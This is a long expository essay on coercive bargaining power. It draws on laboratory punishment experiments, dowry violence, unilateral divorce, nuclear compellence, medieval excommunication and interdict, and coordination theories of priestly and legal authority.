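The victims paid an average of 8.4 points out of 10 when punishment was profitable and 5.4 when it was not, although they stood to lose the same amount in both versions. Each average comes from eight sessions in which real people played every role. The difference supports the idea that people respond to what a coercer would want to do as well as what he could do. Competition among the victims also contributed to the difference. A coercer who profits from punishment will always punish someone unless everybody pays nearly the maximum, so each victim tried to avoid being one of the two who offered least.

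When punishment is unprofitable, a breakdown between a single coercer and a single victim leaves the coercer with −1 and the victim with 0, so under Nash's rule the victim should hand over 4.5. The sociologists' own formula gives the same number. Victims actually handed over more, whereas partners in the button experiment gave up much less than Nash's theory predicts.

Two differences between the experiments probably matter here. A coercer gave up only 1 point to destroy as many as 10, while the button's holder gave up between 21 and 51 tokens to press it. The coercer also met the same five people round after round, so he could punish someone early and collect from all of them later. Both differences make it easier to believe that someone will carry out a threat at a loss to himself, as models of credibility would suggest.

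Emanuelson and Willer were mainly interested in threats that come from somebody else. For example, a mafia may charge a shopkeeper for protection from other criminals, or a ruler may gain support by pointing to a foreign enemy. In their experiment, an outsider could confiscate the points of up to two people, and a protector could block each confiscation at a cost of 1. The protector asked for payment in advance.

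When the outsider was sure to strike unless everyone paid the maximum, people paid the protector 8.45 points, practically the same as people paid a coercer who profited from punishment. When they could negotiate the price with the protector, they paid 4.0 points, less than the 5.3 that the formula predicted and the 5.4 that people paid a coercer who made his own threats.

People may have found the outsider's threat less believable, or they may have hoped the protector would block it even if they paid little. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The samples were also small, with seven or eight groups of students in each version, and the figure of 5.4 came from a study published in 1987.

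### Why people rarely punish

The button experiment and the coercion games give one side a special ability to punish. In many relationships, though, both sides can help and hurt each other. The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years studying such relationships in the laboratory. Her subjects interacted in small networks where each person could repeatedly add to or subtract from another's earnings. They didn't negotiate, so they had no binding agreement about what would follow when one rewarded or punished another.

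In Molm's (1997) *Dependence and risk*, some subjects were at a disadvantage because they depended on a partner who could get rewards elsewhere. They could even things up by punishing the partner, taking money from him whenever he failed to reward them. But even subjects with a strong incentive to coerce punished very rarely, and they gave up before punishment could influence the partner.

Rare punishment is consistent with bargaining theory, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. But if threats were working in these experiments, subjects who could punish should have received better treatment from their partners. The ability to punish had only weak effects, so effective threats don't explain why punishment was rare.

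One reason is that people can use the power to reward without meaning to. If A has two possible partners and deals with one, the other goes without and has a reason to offer more next time, as in Emerson's example of the third child. Punishment has to be deliberate. To gain from it, a person has to notice when the partner fails to reward him and respond consistently, which takes information and skill.

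A second reason is risk. Molm (1997), in *The effects of coercion*, says that fear of loss, dependence and norms of fairness hold people back. Suppose a disadvantaged person gets 3 from his partner each round. If he punishes the partner, he might raise this to 5, or the partner might retaliate by giving him nothing. He should punish only if he thinks the chance of success is above 60%, and he may need better odds than that if he dislikes a loss more than he would enjoy an equal gain. The people with the most reason to coerce are therefore often the least able to risk it, because they depend on the partner for what they already have.

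When the experiments removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more and their power to punish became more effective. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation was part of the problem. It also counts against a common view that coercion works less well the more people use it, at least where the target can't strike back. Molm also found that reward and punishment had equal effects when people had only one of the two. But the subjects did not negotiate, so the experiments test Nash's prediction about the terms of an agreement less directly than they test how people use an ability to hurt others.

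### Punishment among allies

Punishment worked much better in an experiment where it was free and anonymous. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives*, Oliver (1984) studied how weak people can unite against a strong one. Four students bargained over 100 points, worth $2, with a strong fifth player who secretly worked for the experimenter. The strong player could share the points with any one student, or all four students could agree to share them among themselves.

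The four students would get 25 each if they formed a group. But the strong player usually offered one of them an even split, and any student who got that offer could double his share by accepting it. In earlier experiments with similar games, the strong player was in the winning group 80% to 95% of the time.

After each round, every student could give points to the other students or take points from them. Giving and taking were free, and nobody learned who had given or taken what. Each student could give at most 5, 20 or 35 points per round, and the limit on taking was also 5, 20 or 35 points. The 216 students played in 54 groups, for ten rounds each.

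The ability to punish made the students significantly more likely to stand together, while the ability to reward did not. Oliver had predicted this from the payoffs. A deserter could gain at most 70 points, by getting 95 from the strong player instead of 25. The other three could each punish him by 35 points, and the total of 105 was more than he could gain. But if all four stood together, they would have to divide their rewards among four people, so each could expect at most 35, which was less than the possible gain from deserting.

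Punishment had an advantage because only one person needed to be punished. In experiments on persuading a single individual, researchers had found that rewards worked as well as punishments or better. An arts fund that needs 5% of the population to contribute does better to thank its donors than to punish everyone else, but a strike needs nearly everyone, so the union does better to threaten strike-breakers.

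In an earlier experiment by Oliver, three weak players stood together in 20% of rounds without punishment and in 62% with it. In the 1984 experiment, weak players did so in only 10% to 20% of rounds when the available rewards and punishments were too small to outweigh the gain from deserting. Larger incentives had a clear effect only in the last five rounds, after the students had had time to learn.

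The weak players used their ability to hurt each other to get a better deal from a strong player who could not be punished at all. Looking only at what they could do to the strong player would miss this. The result also shows how Molm's subjects might have behaved with less to fear. Oliver's students used 64% of their available punishment against deserters, who couldn't tell whom to retaliate against.

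Punishment was the best way to hold the weak players together, but it also gave them a reason to fall out. Even after all four had stood together, they used 20% of their available punishments on one another, though this could only weaken the alliance. In many groups, being able to punish increased the risk of a cycle of retaliation.

### When both sides can do harm

*Power Processes in Bargaining* (Lawler, 1992) reviews a series of experiments on bargaining when both sides can punish, but one can do more damage than the other. Two people representing opposing groups exchanged offers over several rounds, and in each round they could also destroy some of the other's resources. The experimenters varied how much each could destroy, for example 10% or 90%.

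When the two sides had equal power, they did each other less damage if both were able to do a lot. In one of the studies, this happened mainly in the later rounds, after they had seen the consequences of attacking. When their power was unequal, both did more damage, and the weaker side attacked about as often as the stronger. Lawler's explanation is that the stronger side is less afraid of retaliation, while the weaker side expects to be attacked and wants to show that it will resist.

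In the experiments, the total amount of power affected how much damage the two sides did, and an advantage provoked resistance. Nash's formula doesn't predict these results, since under it an equal increase in both sides' power to hurt would change nothing and neither side would carry out its threat. An advantage may therefore be worth less than the formula implies, because the stronger side also suffers damage during the bargaining.

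However, these studies measured the average concessions and attacks of each pair, so they don't show whether the stronger side got better terms. Their findings also apply only where the weaker side can do significant harm. Not every experiment found that mutual power prevents conflict. In a well-known game from the early 1960s, two players ran rival trucking companies. Giving them the ability to block each other's road led them to use it and then to retaliate.

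Lawler also reviewed experiments in which people's only leverage was the option of dealing with someone else. Being able to refuse someone doesn't produce an agreement unless the refusal would hurt. When both sides had poor alternatives, they usually agreed more than half the time, with rates such as 63% and 75%. When both had good alternatives, the rates were as low as 13% and 19%.

### Violence and exit in marriage

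Researchers can't randomly assign the ability to hurt outside the laboratory, but they can study relationships in which people have much more at stake. In *Terror as a Bargaining Instrument*, Bloch and Rao (2002) studied marriages in three villages in southern India. A bride's parents usually pay a dowry when she marries, and some husbands later beat their wives to make the parents pay more. The parents can't easily take their daughter back, partly because a separated woman may have little chance of marrying again.

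Bloch and Rao combined interviews with a survey of families from a potters' caste. They found that a woman was more likely to be beaten if her family had paid a small dowry, and also if her family was rich. The second result makes sense if the husband is bargaining with her parents, because rich parents have more to give, but it is hard to explain if violence only expresses poverty or frustration.

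The threat in these marriages is easy to believe because the husband may lose little by carrying it out. He can also repeat it whenever he wants more money. If the wife's parents refuse, the harm falls mainly on her, and they care about her even though she is not a party to the bargain. But the survey was small and covered one caste in one area. Families that paid low dowries may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the violence, so the pattern fits the bargaining explanation but doesn't prove it.

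If violence is a way of getting better terms, it should become less useful when the victim can leave. Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, tested this using death records and two national surveys of family violence. They compared American states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times, mostly in the 1970s. Unilateral divorce lets one spouse end the marriage without the other's consent.

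In the states that changed their laws, domestic violence fell by about 30%. The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10%, and suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%. Being able to leave therefore seems to have protected people against a partner's power to hurt them, as bargaining theory predicts.

Part of the fall may have come from violent marriages ending rather than from better behaviour in marriages that continued. Bargaining theory would explain only the better behaviour. The figure for domestic violence also comes from what people told interviewers in just two years, 1976 and 1985, and the states that changed their laws may also have been changing in other ways. The study measures violence and deaths, so it provides little evidence on whether wives got better terms on matters such as money or housework.

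### Strength and anger

In *Formidability and the Logic of Human Anger*, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) looked for the same relationship in everyday disputes. They proposed that anger evolved as a way of bargaining, in which an angry person gets others to treat him better by threatening to harm them or stop helping them. If so, people who can do more harm, or whose help others value more, should get angry more easily and win more arguments.

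Researchers measured the physical strength of American students and asked them about their tempers and their success in conflicts. Stronger men were more prone to anger, said they won more conflicts and felt entitled to better treatment. They had also been in more fights and were more in favour of using force, even between countries, where their own strength could not affect the outcome. Among women, anger was more closely related to attractiveness than to strength.

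Anger could help make threats credible, because an angry person may carry out a threat even at a loss, and others can see that he is angry. This fits the view of some participants in the button experiment that anger was the main reason to press the button. However, the strong students reported their own good results. A confident man may exaggerate both how angry he gets and how often he wins, and the study didn't observe the terms of any actual bargain. The results for attractive women also suggest that withholding benefits can substitute for imposing costs, so the study is not evidence that force has a special role.

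### States with nuclear weapons

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* argues that nuclear weapons, despite their destructive power, are unusually bad at compellence, which means getting another state to change what it is doing. It proposes that a threat works better if the state making it can seize whatever is in dispute, and if carrying out the threat would do that state little harm. The coercers who collected 8.4 points out of 10 met both conditions, since they could take what they had asked for and make a profit. The holders of the red button met neither, because they could only destroy, and doing so would have badly harmed them too.

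The answer is less certain for states, because they choose when to make threats. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides of the debate about nuclear compellence have failed to account properly for these choices. For instance, a government that expects to lose a confrontation with a nuclear power may give way before anyone threatens it. The threats that historians can count would then be aimed mostly at governments unusually determined to resist, and their success rate would understate the weapons' real influence.

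The holders who armed the red button were similarly selective. They tended to use the warning on partners who were already making low offers. Heinicke and colleagues could see this because they had recorded every offer before and after the warning, which historians of nuclear crises can seldom do.

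## Do priests rule by imposing costs on believers?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a strong reason to think priests do rule this way. He argued that no state can last if anyone except the sovereign "hath a power of giving greater rewards than Life" or of inflicting punishments worse than death. Eternal torment is worse than death, so a subject who thinks a priest controls it has more to fear from the priest than from the king. Hobbes meant this as a warning, and he wrote it soon after a civil war fought partly over religion.

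His argument fits the condition for compliance given earlier, (p − q) × h > c. Here h is how bad a man thinks hell would be, and p − q is how much he thinks defying the priest would raise his chance of going there. Suppose a king orders him to swear an oath and a priest forbids it. The man thinks the king will execute him with probability 0.5 if he refuses, and he counts death as a loss of 10,000, so refusing has an expected loss of 5,000. He counts hell as a loss of 1,000,000 and thinks swearing would raise his chance of going there by 1 percentage point. Swearing therefore has a larger expected loss, 10,000, so he refuses.

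An unbeliever thinks the priest has no effect on what happens after death, so for him p − q is zero. The deterrent is therefore zero too, however horrible hell is supposed to be, and he swears. A doubter who gives the priest's teaching a 1 in 10 chance of being true expects a loss of 1,000, so he also swears. These answers assume that hell is a finite loss. If it were infinite, the slightest suspicion that the priest was right would outweigh anything a king could do. Medieval Christians defied the clergy quite often, so many of them can't have reasoned this way.

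A preacher who only warns of hell imposes no cost himself, but a Catholic priest can also refuse absolution, the forgiveness he pronounces in God's name after a confession. A parishioner who confesses to stealing money may expect the priest to refuse absolution unless he returns the money. If the parishioner thinks an unforgiven theft will count against him after death, the priest can impose a cost on him without making a threat.

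Hobbes tried to reduce both h and p − q. He argued that hellfire is a metaphor, taken partly from a valley near Jerusalem where people burned the city's refuse, and that the Bible never promises the damned eternal life. They would suffer for a time and then die a second death. If the man in the example counts this as a loss of 30,000, his expected loss from swearing the oath is only 300. To reduce the probability, chapter 43 argues, in the study guide LitCharts' summary, that Christians can obey their sovereign without losing their salvation, and that disobeying him is the greater offence in God's eyes. A man who accepted this would see no risk in ignoring a priest who told him to disobey the king.

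### Three kinds of cost

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of power "hierocratic coercion", getting people to obey by granting or denying religious benefits. He defined a church as an organisation whose staff claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of this coercion, much as a state's staff claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. For Weber, the benefits could belong to this world or the next, as long as controlling them could give the clergy control over people.

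A religious official can expose someone to three kinds of loss, which depend on different people's beliefs.

| Cost of disobeying | Who carries it out | Whose belief it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment after death | God, as the target sees it | The target's |
| Loss of sacraments or membership | The official | The target's, since he has to value them |
| Shunning, arrest or loss of legal rights | Neighbours, courts and sheriffs | Other people's |

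Whether denying someone the sacraments withholds a benefit or imposes a cost depends on the baseline, as with the warehouse worker's job. Weber pointed out that people are born into a church but choose to join a sect. For most medieval Christians, receiving the sacraments was therefore normal, and losing them made their lives worse than before.

### What excommunication did

Excommunication, the medieval Church's severest penalty, combined all three kinds of cost. The historian Felicity Hill explains in *Excommunication and Politics in Thirteenth-Century England* (2016) that, in principle, an excommunicate could not receive the sacraments or take part in worship, other Christians had to shun him, and he risked hell if he died without absolution. In an article for History Today, Hill recounts that preachers told stories of excommunicates who dropped dead or boiled in hell. Clergy ended the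 ceremony by putting out candles that represented the souls of the condemned.

Friends and neighbours were not supposed to talk, eat, drink or trade with an excommunicate, and anyone who talked to one incurred a lesser excommunication. Oliver's students could punish deserters without losing anything themselves, but the Church went further by penalizing people who didn't punish. It allowed some exceptions, so people didn't have to shun their husbands or wives.

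Excommunicates also lost their standing in church and secular courts. Alice Clement spent 40 years trying to claim an inheritance and lost in the 1220s because she was an excommunicate. The Church regarded her as a runaway nun, although she said she had entered the nunnery as a child and against her will. She would have had to return to the nunnery to get absolution, and nuns could not inherit. Alice would have lost the inheritance even if she had not believed in hell.

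Some offences brought excommunication automatically. Under a rule of 1139, a man who assaulted a cleric was excommunicated at once, without a bishop having to sentence him. This made the threat more credible in the way Schelling recommended, because nobody had to decide to carry it out. But if nobody else knew about the assault, nobody would shun the attacker, and the penalty would affect only his conscience.

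English bishops could add prison to these penalties. If an excommunicate had made no real effort to reconcile after 40 days, his bishop could ask the royal chancery to have him arrested, and the chancery would routinely send an order to the local sheriff. According to Logan (1968), in *Excommunication and the Secular Arm in Medieval England*, about 7,600 of these requests survive from 1200 to the Reformation. They concern almost 17,000 people, or roughly 50 a year. Some targets were clergy. Salzman (1942), in *Sussex Excommunicates*, prints a request for action against a Sussex priest, Richard of Arlington, who had ignored his sentence for more than 40 days.

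The bishop could have someone arrested only because the king lent him a sheriff. The king accepted requests for arrest from bishops but not from lesser church judges, because bishops held baronies from him and he could put pressure on them. So this part of a bishop's power depended on the king, and he could hardly use it against him.

Popes could pressure a king with an interdict, which stopped most church services and sacraments throughout a territory. Innocent III imposed one on England in 1208 because King John would not accept Stephen Langton as archbishop of Canterbury. For six years, most people could not hear mass or have a church burial, although priests still baptised babies and heard the confessions of the dying.

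Most of the people who suffered had no part in the quarrel. The interdict was meant to make John give way by hurting others, much as the Indian husbands beat their wives to get money from the wives' parents. It could work only if John cared about his subjects' distress or feared what they might do. He responded by seizing the clergy's property and making many of them pay to get it back. For several years the interdict may have hurt the English Church more than it hurt John, which would make it a bad threat in Nash's theory.

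### Sentences that people ignored

Innocent excommunicated John himself in 1209, and John went on ruling for more than three years. He made peace only when he faced both deposition and a French invasion. Ordinary people held out too. In 1229 the townspeople of Dunstable, in a dispute with the local priory over taxes, declared they would rather go to hell than submit. In 1300 a London wine merchant named Ralph had been under excommunication for over three years, apparently with his business intact. His offence was failing to carry out a will properly, which his customers may not have thought very serious.

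The chronicler Matthew Paris wrote that the English feared excommunication more than any other nation. Many modern historians think it had lost most of its force by the thirteenth century because the clergy used it too often and for trivial reasons. Michael Prestwich found only one occasion in English politics that century, in 1234, when the threat of excommunication worked. Hill accepts that overuse weakened the penalty. But she argues that private fear mattered little if the social and public consequences took effect, and that the community's response was as important as the excommunicate's.

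Believers could also have good reason to delay repenting. The Church gave absolution to anyone who repented, and on a deathbed anyone could in theory provide it. Suppose an excommunicate is certain he will go to hell if he dies without absolution, and counts that as a loss of 1,000,000. If he has a 2% chance of dying in the coming year and no hope of a deathbed absolution, his expected loss from staying excommunicated for the year is 20,000. If he expects to have time to repent unless he dies suddenly, and the chance of sudden death is 1 in 1,000, his expected loss is only 1,000. A man with 2,000 a year at stake in a dispute could then hold out and settle later, without doubting anything the Church had taught him.

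The surviving cases probably make the penalty look weaker than it was. Canon law required a warning before a sentence, so the people most afraid of excommunication could give way in time to avoid it. The arrest requests are even more biased, since they cover only people who had already held out for 40 days. Historians of nuclear threats face the same selection problem. Hill notes that the vast majority of excommunicates eventually made peace with the Church, including the people of Dunstable, but this doesn't show how many gave in because they feared hell and how many because they were tired of being outcasts.

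Some people ignored a sentence of excommunication because they thought it was unjust. If a man expects God to uphold only fair sentences, p − q is close to zero for one he thinks unfair, even if he dreads hell. A robber's gun works just as well for an unfair demand. Churchmen could also undermine the penalty by changing their minds about what deserved it. Salzman notes that a papal bull of 1296 automatically excommunicated royal officials who taxed the clergy, and any clergy who paid. In the fourteenth century, bishops were excommunicating clergy who did not pay.

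### The king in the snow

The best-known excommunication of the Middle Ages worked at first against Henry IV of Germany but later failed. In January 1076, after a quarrel over who should be archbishop of Milan, Henry and most of his bishops called on Pope Gregory VII to resign. Gregory responded in February by excommunicating Henry, suspending him as king and releasing his subjects from their oaths of loyalty.

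Many German princes already wanted to be rid of Henry, who had only recently put down a revolt in Saxony. In October they agreed to stop recognising him as king unless he obtained absolution within a year of his excommunication, and they invited Gregory to Germany to judge the dispute. Henry crossed the Alps in midwinter to reach Gregory before he got to Germany. In January 1077, by Gregory's account, Henry stood barefoot for three days outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory absolved him.

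Henry may have feared for his soul, but he seems to have been more afraid of losing his crown. He had lived with the sentence for 11 months and sought absolution only when the princes' deadline was about a month away. Gregory's position was also weaker than it looked. A priest could hardly turn away a penitent king, and by absolving Henry, Gregory gave up his main hold over him.

Some of the princes elected a rival king, Rudolf, that March anyway. In 1080 Gregory excommunicated Henry again and recognised Rudolf. This time most of the bishops in Germany and northern Italy stayed with Henry, and a group of them elected their own pope. Rudolf died in October from wounds received in battle. Henry took Rome in 1084, his pope crowned him emperor, and Gregory died in exile the next year.

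The Church taught the same thing about the fate of excommunicates in 1080 as in 1076, so a change in doctrine can't explain the difference. Henry had more support the second time, and he had found another pope. Fewer people may also have thought the second excommunication was just. Whichever mattered most, the cost of defying Gregory depended heavily on how bishops and princes responded.

### Bargaining over bishops

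Later popes and rulers settled the dispute over appointing bishops through agreements made in London and Paris in 1107 and at Worms in 1122. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita analyses these agreements as a bargain in *The Invention of Power* (2022). In his account, the pope proposed a bishop and the ruler could accept or reject him. Until they agreed on a bishop, the post stayed vacant and the ruler collected the income of the diocese.

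This income improves the ruler's terms, as would any other payment he receives for as long as a dispute lasts. Suppose a king and a pope would each value a completely loyal bishop at 100, and they can compromise on one with divided loyalties. If neither gains anything from a vacancy, Nash's rule gives each of them 50. If the vacant diocese would pay the king 10, he gets a bishop worth 55 to him, and if it would pay him 60, he gets one worth 80. Kings therefore had more influence over bishops in richer dioceses. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this gave kings a reason to promote economic growth and popes a reason to hinder it.

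He uses this to explain why Europe diverged from the rest of the world after the year 1000. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invention of Power* (2022), he says Europe differed because its religious and political leaders were separate people who competed for control over a long period. The blog post broadly accepts this but adds geography, political fragmentation and imperialism as other causes. The historian Miles Pattenden's much more hostile review, *The concordat game* (2022), objects to academics who use claims of statistical significance to shield historical arguments from criticism.

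The theory also has historical difficulties. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that popes controlled the appointment of bishops until the agreements gave rulers influence over it. The more common view is that kings and emperors largely chose their own bishops until reforming popes challenged the practice. Kings could also profit from vacancies without the agreements. William II of England, who died in 1100, left Canterbury without an archbishop for about four years and took its revenues.

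Even if the theory is right, the pope's influence in this bargain comes from his right to propose candidates, not from the threat of hell. The account supports the view that popes and kings bargained over costs, but it does little to explain why a parishioner would obey a priest.

### Does a priest need a monopoly?

If priests have power because they control access to something people need, competition should weaken them. A sinner who can get absolution from a rival priest is like an applicant who can choose between Kohlberg and Neyman's two regulators. Henry IV gained such a choice when his bishops elected another pope.

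The economist Peter Leeson came to a similar conclusion from studying monks who cursed people for stealing their property. *God Damn* (Leeson 2014) argues that curses can deter rational thieves only under three conditions. The curses must fit what the thieves already believe. The monks must have a monopoly on cursing, since a thief who could curse them back would have less to fear. The curses must also be impossible to disprove. If monks promised that lightning would kill a thief by Friday and he was still alive on Saturday, everyone would lower their estimate of p, but nobody could check a curse that took effect after death.

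Leeson's evidence that the curses worked is weaker than his account of how they could have worked. On Oxford University Press's blog, he argues that monks would not have kept cursing people unless they expected it to protect their property, and that they were probably right. But cursing took little effort, and monks used it when they had no public authority to turn to, so they might have continued even if it rarely worked. They might also have continued because they were angry, like some of the people who held the red button.

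Priests in ancient Greece, by contrast, had no monopoly. Tridimas (2021), in *Religion without doctrine or clergy*, describes them as part-time laymen who performed rituals at a particular temple. Some inherited the position and others got it by lot. They had no hierarchy or special training, and the city-state regulated the public rituals. In some cases any man could perform a sacrifice, the central act of worship. Priests had no scripture to interpret, and they weren't the only people who could read, since literacy was fairly widespread.

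Tridimas uses a model to explain why these priests didn't organise to demand privileges. Let P be the chance that an organised group would succeed, B what each member would gain if it did, and C what belonging would cost each member. A member's expected gain is

U = P × B − C

Another member raises P, but also raises C because a larger group has more trouble agreeing. The group grows until the rise in C matches the rise in expected benefit. Suppose a new member would raise P by 5 percentage points and C by 2. If B is 100, he adds 5 to the expected benefit, and the group should admit him. When people worship many gods, they spread their offerings among many temples. If this reduces B to 30, he adds only 1.5, which is less than the increase in C, so the group doesn't grow. If adding members isn't worthwhile even at the start, the group never forms. Having many gods also raises C, because their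 priests have less in common. In a democracy, each new member raises P by less, because the citizens who would have to grant the privileges don't share a king's interests.

The weakness of Greek priests fits the prediction, but the model assumes these effects and doesn't test them. Greek priests also lacked other possible sources of power. In Homer's afterlife, nobody was rewarded or punished for their conduct in life, and the gods gave no moral rules to enforce. Without a belief in such punishment, p − q is zero for everyone, so Greek priests could not have threatened people with hell even with a monopoly.

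Two comparisons help separate the possible causes. Sparta was not a democracy, yet its kings ran its religious affairs rather than a separate priestly class, so democracy can't be the whole explanation. Hindus also worship many gods, but their priests kept a monopoly on ritual services and the privileges of their caste. Tridimas reports an explanation based on what people thought the gods wanted. Greek gods rewarded the size of an offering, which encouraged people to spread their gifts among several gods. In later Hinduism, gods rewarded devotion, so worshippers concentrated on one god, and priests who expected to deal with each other repeatedly had a reason to cooperate. The Hindu case suggests that a monopoly matters more than the number of gods, although the two civilisations differ in too many ways for this to be firm evidence.

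### Why would anyone believe the priest?

Unlike a robber's gun, a priest's refusal of absolution frightens only people who believe both in hell and in the priest's power to absolve them. In 1520 Martin Luther publicly burned the papal decree that threatened him with excommunication. He still thought damnation was a terrible harm (h was enormous), but he no longer believed that the pope could bring it about (p − q was zero).

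Shunning and arrest can hurt someone who rejects the priest's authority, as Alice Clement's case shows. But the neighbours, judge and sheriff who impose these penalties need a reason to do so. They may accept the priest's authority themselves, or they may act because they expect everyone else to, which is also how a cleric can rouse a crowd.

The clergy did much to create the beliefs on which their penalties depended, since much of what people knew about hell came from sermons. Weber thought that every system of authority tries to cultivate belief in its legitimacy, because habit, affection and self-interest are not reliable enough to sustain it. He also held that a prophet's authority depends on his followers' recognition, which they may withdraw if he goes too long without success. A prophet therefore can't win his first followers by threatening punishment, because they would fear it only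 if they already believed in him.

Like Nash's 1950 model, a cost-based explanation of priestly power takes its starting numbers, here p and h, as given. We can use them to work out how much a believer would give up to avoid damnation, but not to explain why he thinks this particular priest can damn him.

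## Do priests have power because they coordinate other people?

Kings face a problem similar to the priest's. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the many submit so easily to the few, because the governed always have force on their side. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

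Suppose a sultan has 1,000 guards and 100,000 subjects. The guards can frighten the subjects, but the sultan can't frighten 1,000 armed men by himself. Each guard may obey because he wants his pay, because he thinks the sultan has a right to rule, or because he expects the other 999 to punish him if he refuses. Hume accepted that fear and pay matter but called them secondary, since a ruler can use them only if people already obey him. He argued that a tyrant's own strength doesn't reach far, and that the rest of his power depends on what people themselves think or on "the presumed opinion of others".

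People's beliefs about each other's loyalty can keep a ruler in power even when those beliefs are wrong. If every guard hates the sultan but believes the others are loyal, every guard will obey. On Hume's account, a priest without soldiers is less of an exception than he seems, because a ruler with soldiers also depends on followers he can't force.

### Market day

Suppose a village holds one market a week, on either Thursday or Friday. Every villager prefers Friday, but going is worthwhile only if the others are there. The table gives the payoffs for one villager.

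| | Others go on Thursday | Others go on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| He goes on Thursday | 8 | 0 |
| He goes on Friday | 0 | 10 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, and there is more than one stable outcome. Suppose the priest announces in church that the market will be on Thursday, and a villager expects the others to follow. The villager gets 8 by going on Thursday and 0 by going on Friday, so he goes on Thursday. He does this although he would have preferred Friday and the priest will not punish anyone who stays away. By Dahl's measure, the priest has a good deal of power over him.

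The villager can have reason to follow the priest even if he isn't certain the others will. If he thinks they will follow with probability r, going on Thursday is worth 8r to him and going on Friday is worth 10(1 − r), so he should go on Thursday if r is above about 56%. An atheist who thinks his neighbours listen to the priest has the same reason to go on Thursday.

Speaking in public helps the priest coordinate the villagers. If he told each villager privately, none of them would know whether the others had heard. In church, they all hear the announcement and see one another hearing it, so it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economist Jared Rubin (2025) argues in *Religion, Culture, and Politics* that religious authorities are useful to rulers partly because they have platforms for creating common knowledge.

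McBride (2016), in *A rational choice theory of religious authority*, treats coordination as the purpose of religious authority in general. Economists who study religion had paid more attention to social dilemmas, such as how a congregation deals with members who enjoy its benefits without contributing. McBride argues that coordination may be just as important in religious life, and that rituals help to create religious authority. But ritual can't be enough by itself, because the priests of ancient Greece performed public rituals and had little power.

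People may even coordinate around a dead leader. David-Barrett and Carney (2016), in *The deification of historical figures and the emergence of priesthoods*, propose that once a group passes a certain size, believing that its former leaders still exist helps it keep coordinating efficiently. A dead leader can't change his mind or favour his relatives, but someone has to speak for him, and that person can change the leader's supposed instructions or favour their own relatives.

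### Laws as talk

The same reasoning applies to law. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, point out that a law against theft doesn't physically stop anyone from picking up an object. Police officers, judges and jailers lock up thieves, and they are physically able to do so with or without the law. The paper therefore treats laws as "cheap talk", meaning statements that don't directly change anyone's payoffs. A law affects behaviour when it changes what people expect from one another.

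People sometimes act together as if a law didn't exist, or as if a different one did. For many years Connecticut had a law against selling or using contraceptives, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Americans of Japanese descent and took their property without the legal process that the Constitution guaranteed, and the courts accepted this.

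Mailath and colleagues say that a person has authority over a set of outcomes if he can bring about any one of them by what he says, regardless of what others say. If three friends always eat at the restaurant John suggests, John has authority over where they eat together. He may have no authority to send them to three different restaurants, because each would ignore a suggestion to eat alone. Similarly, the priest may be able to choose the market day but not to make one villager work in his garden, which is the same limit Emerson's university dean had.

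This definition of authority is wider than the one that applied to the soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the speaker has a right to command. A mafia boss can therefore have authority too. The three economists also set aside the possibility that people obey out of guilt or fear of God, so their theory is a useful test of how much power priests could have without those motives.

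In the market game, however, the theory doesn't explain why people follow the priest rather than someone else. If everyone expected the others to follow the baker, they would all do better to follow the baker. Mailath and colleagues call authority "indeterminate" in games like this, since anyone could have it. They suggest that a person could be favoured because he knows more than the others, or because he is so stubborn that he will go only where he wants, so the others have to follow him if they want his company.

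They illustrate the advantage of knowledge with three people who repeatedly have to choose the better of two actions together. The group follows either the majority's advice or one person's. If the majority is wrong and one person disagreed, the group follows him until he is wrong and the other two are right, then goes back to majority rule. If one person is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, then in the long run the group follows the best-informed person about 77% of the time, the majority 19%, and each of the others 2%. Weber thought prophets could lose their followers in much the same way.

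A speaker can also lose authority by using it too freely. Mailath and colleagues imagine drivers deciding whether to obey a speed limit. Speeding saves each driver an inconvenience worth 1 but brings an expected penalty of 2x, where x is the fraction of drivers who obey. The penalty rises with x because the police catch a speeder more easily when few others are speeding. Obeying is worthwhile only if more than half the drivers obey.

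Some drivers are reckless and always speed. They make up a third of all drivers in good times and two-thirds in bad times, and times are good a quarter of the time. A prudent driver doesn't know whether times are good or bad. Even if all the prudent drivers obeyed, he would expect only 7 in 15 drivers to obey, just under half, so he speeds and so does everyone else. If a court can tell good times from bad and announces a speed limit only in good times, the prudent drivers can obey it, because they know that two-thirds of all drivers will. If the court announced a limit every time, the prudent drivers would learn nothing from the announcement and would all speed again. Overuse may have weakened excommunication in a similar way.

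### Settling a quarrel with an oracle

Some announcements coordinate people without giving anyone power over them. In *Oracles*, Leeson (2014) analyses two neighbours who constantly offend each other. After a quarrel, each can apologise or insist on an apology. Suppose that if one insists and the other apologises, the one who insists gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both apologise, each gets 5. If both insist, the quarrel gets worse and each loses 5.

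Leeson expects each neighbour to choose at random if they have no way to coordinate. With these payoffs, each insists half the time, so they clash in a quarter of their quarrels and get an average of 2.5 each. They can do better by asking an oracle who is in the right, even if it answers at random. If each expects the other to follow the answer, neither wants to ignore it. The neighbour it favours gets 10 by insisting and only 5 by apologising, while the other gets 0 by apologising and loses 5 by insisting. If both follow it, they never clash, and each gets an average of 5.

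Leeson applies this to the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. The Azande suspected witchcraft by people with whom they had petty quarrels, and they consulted a poison oracle called benge about how to respond. Leeson argues that benge worked because it gave each side a suitable chance of winning and because people trusted it deeply.

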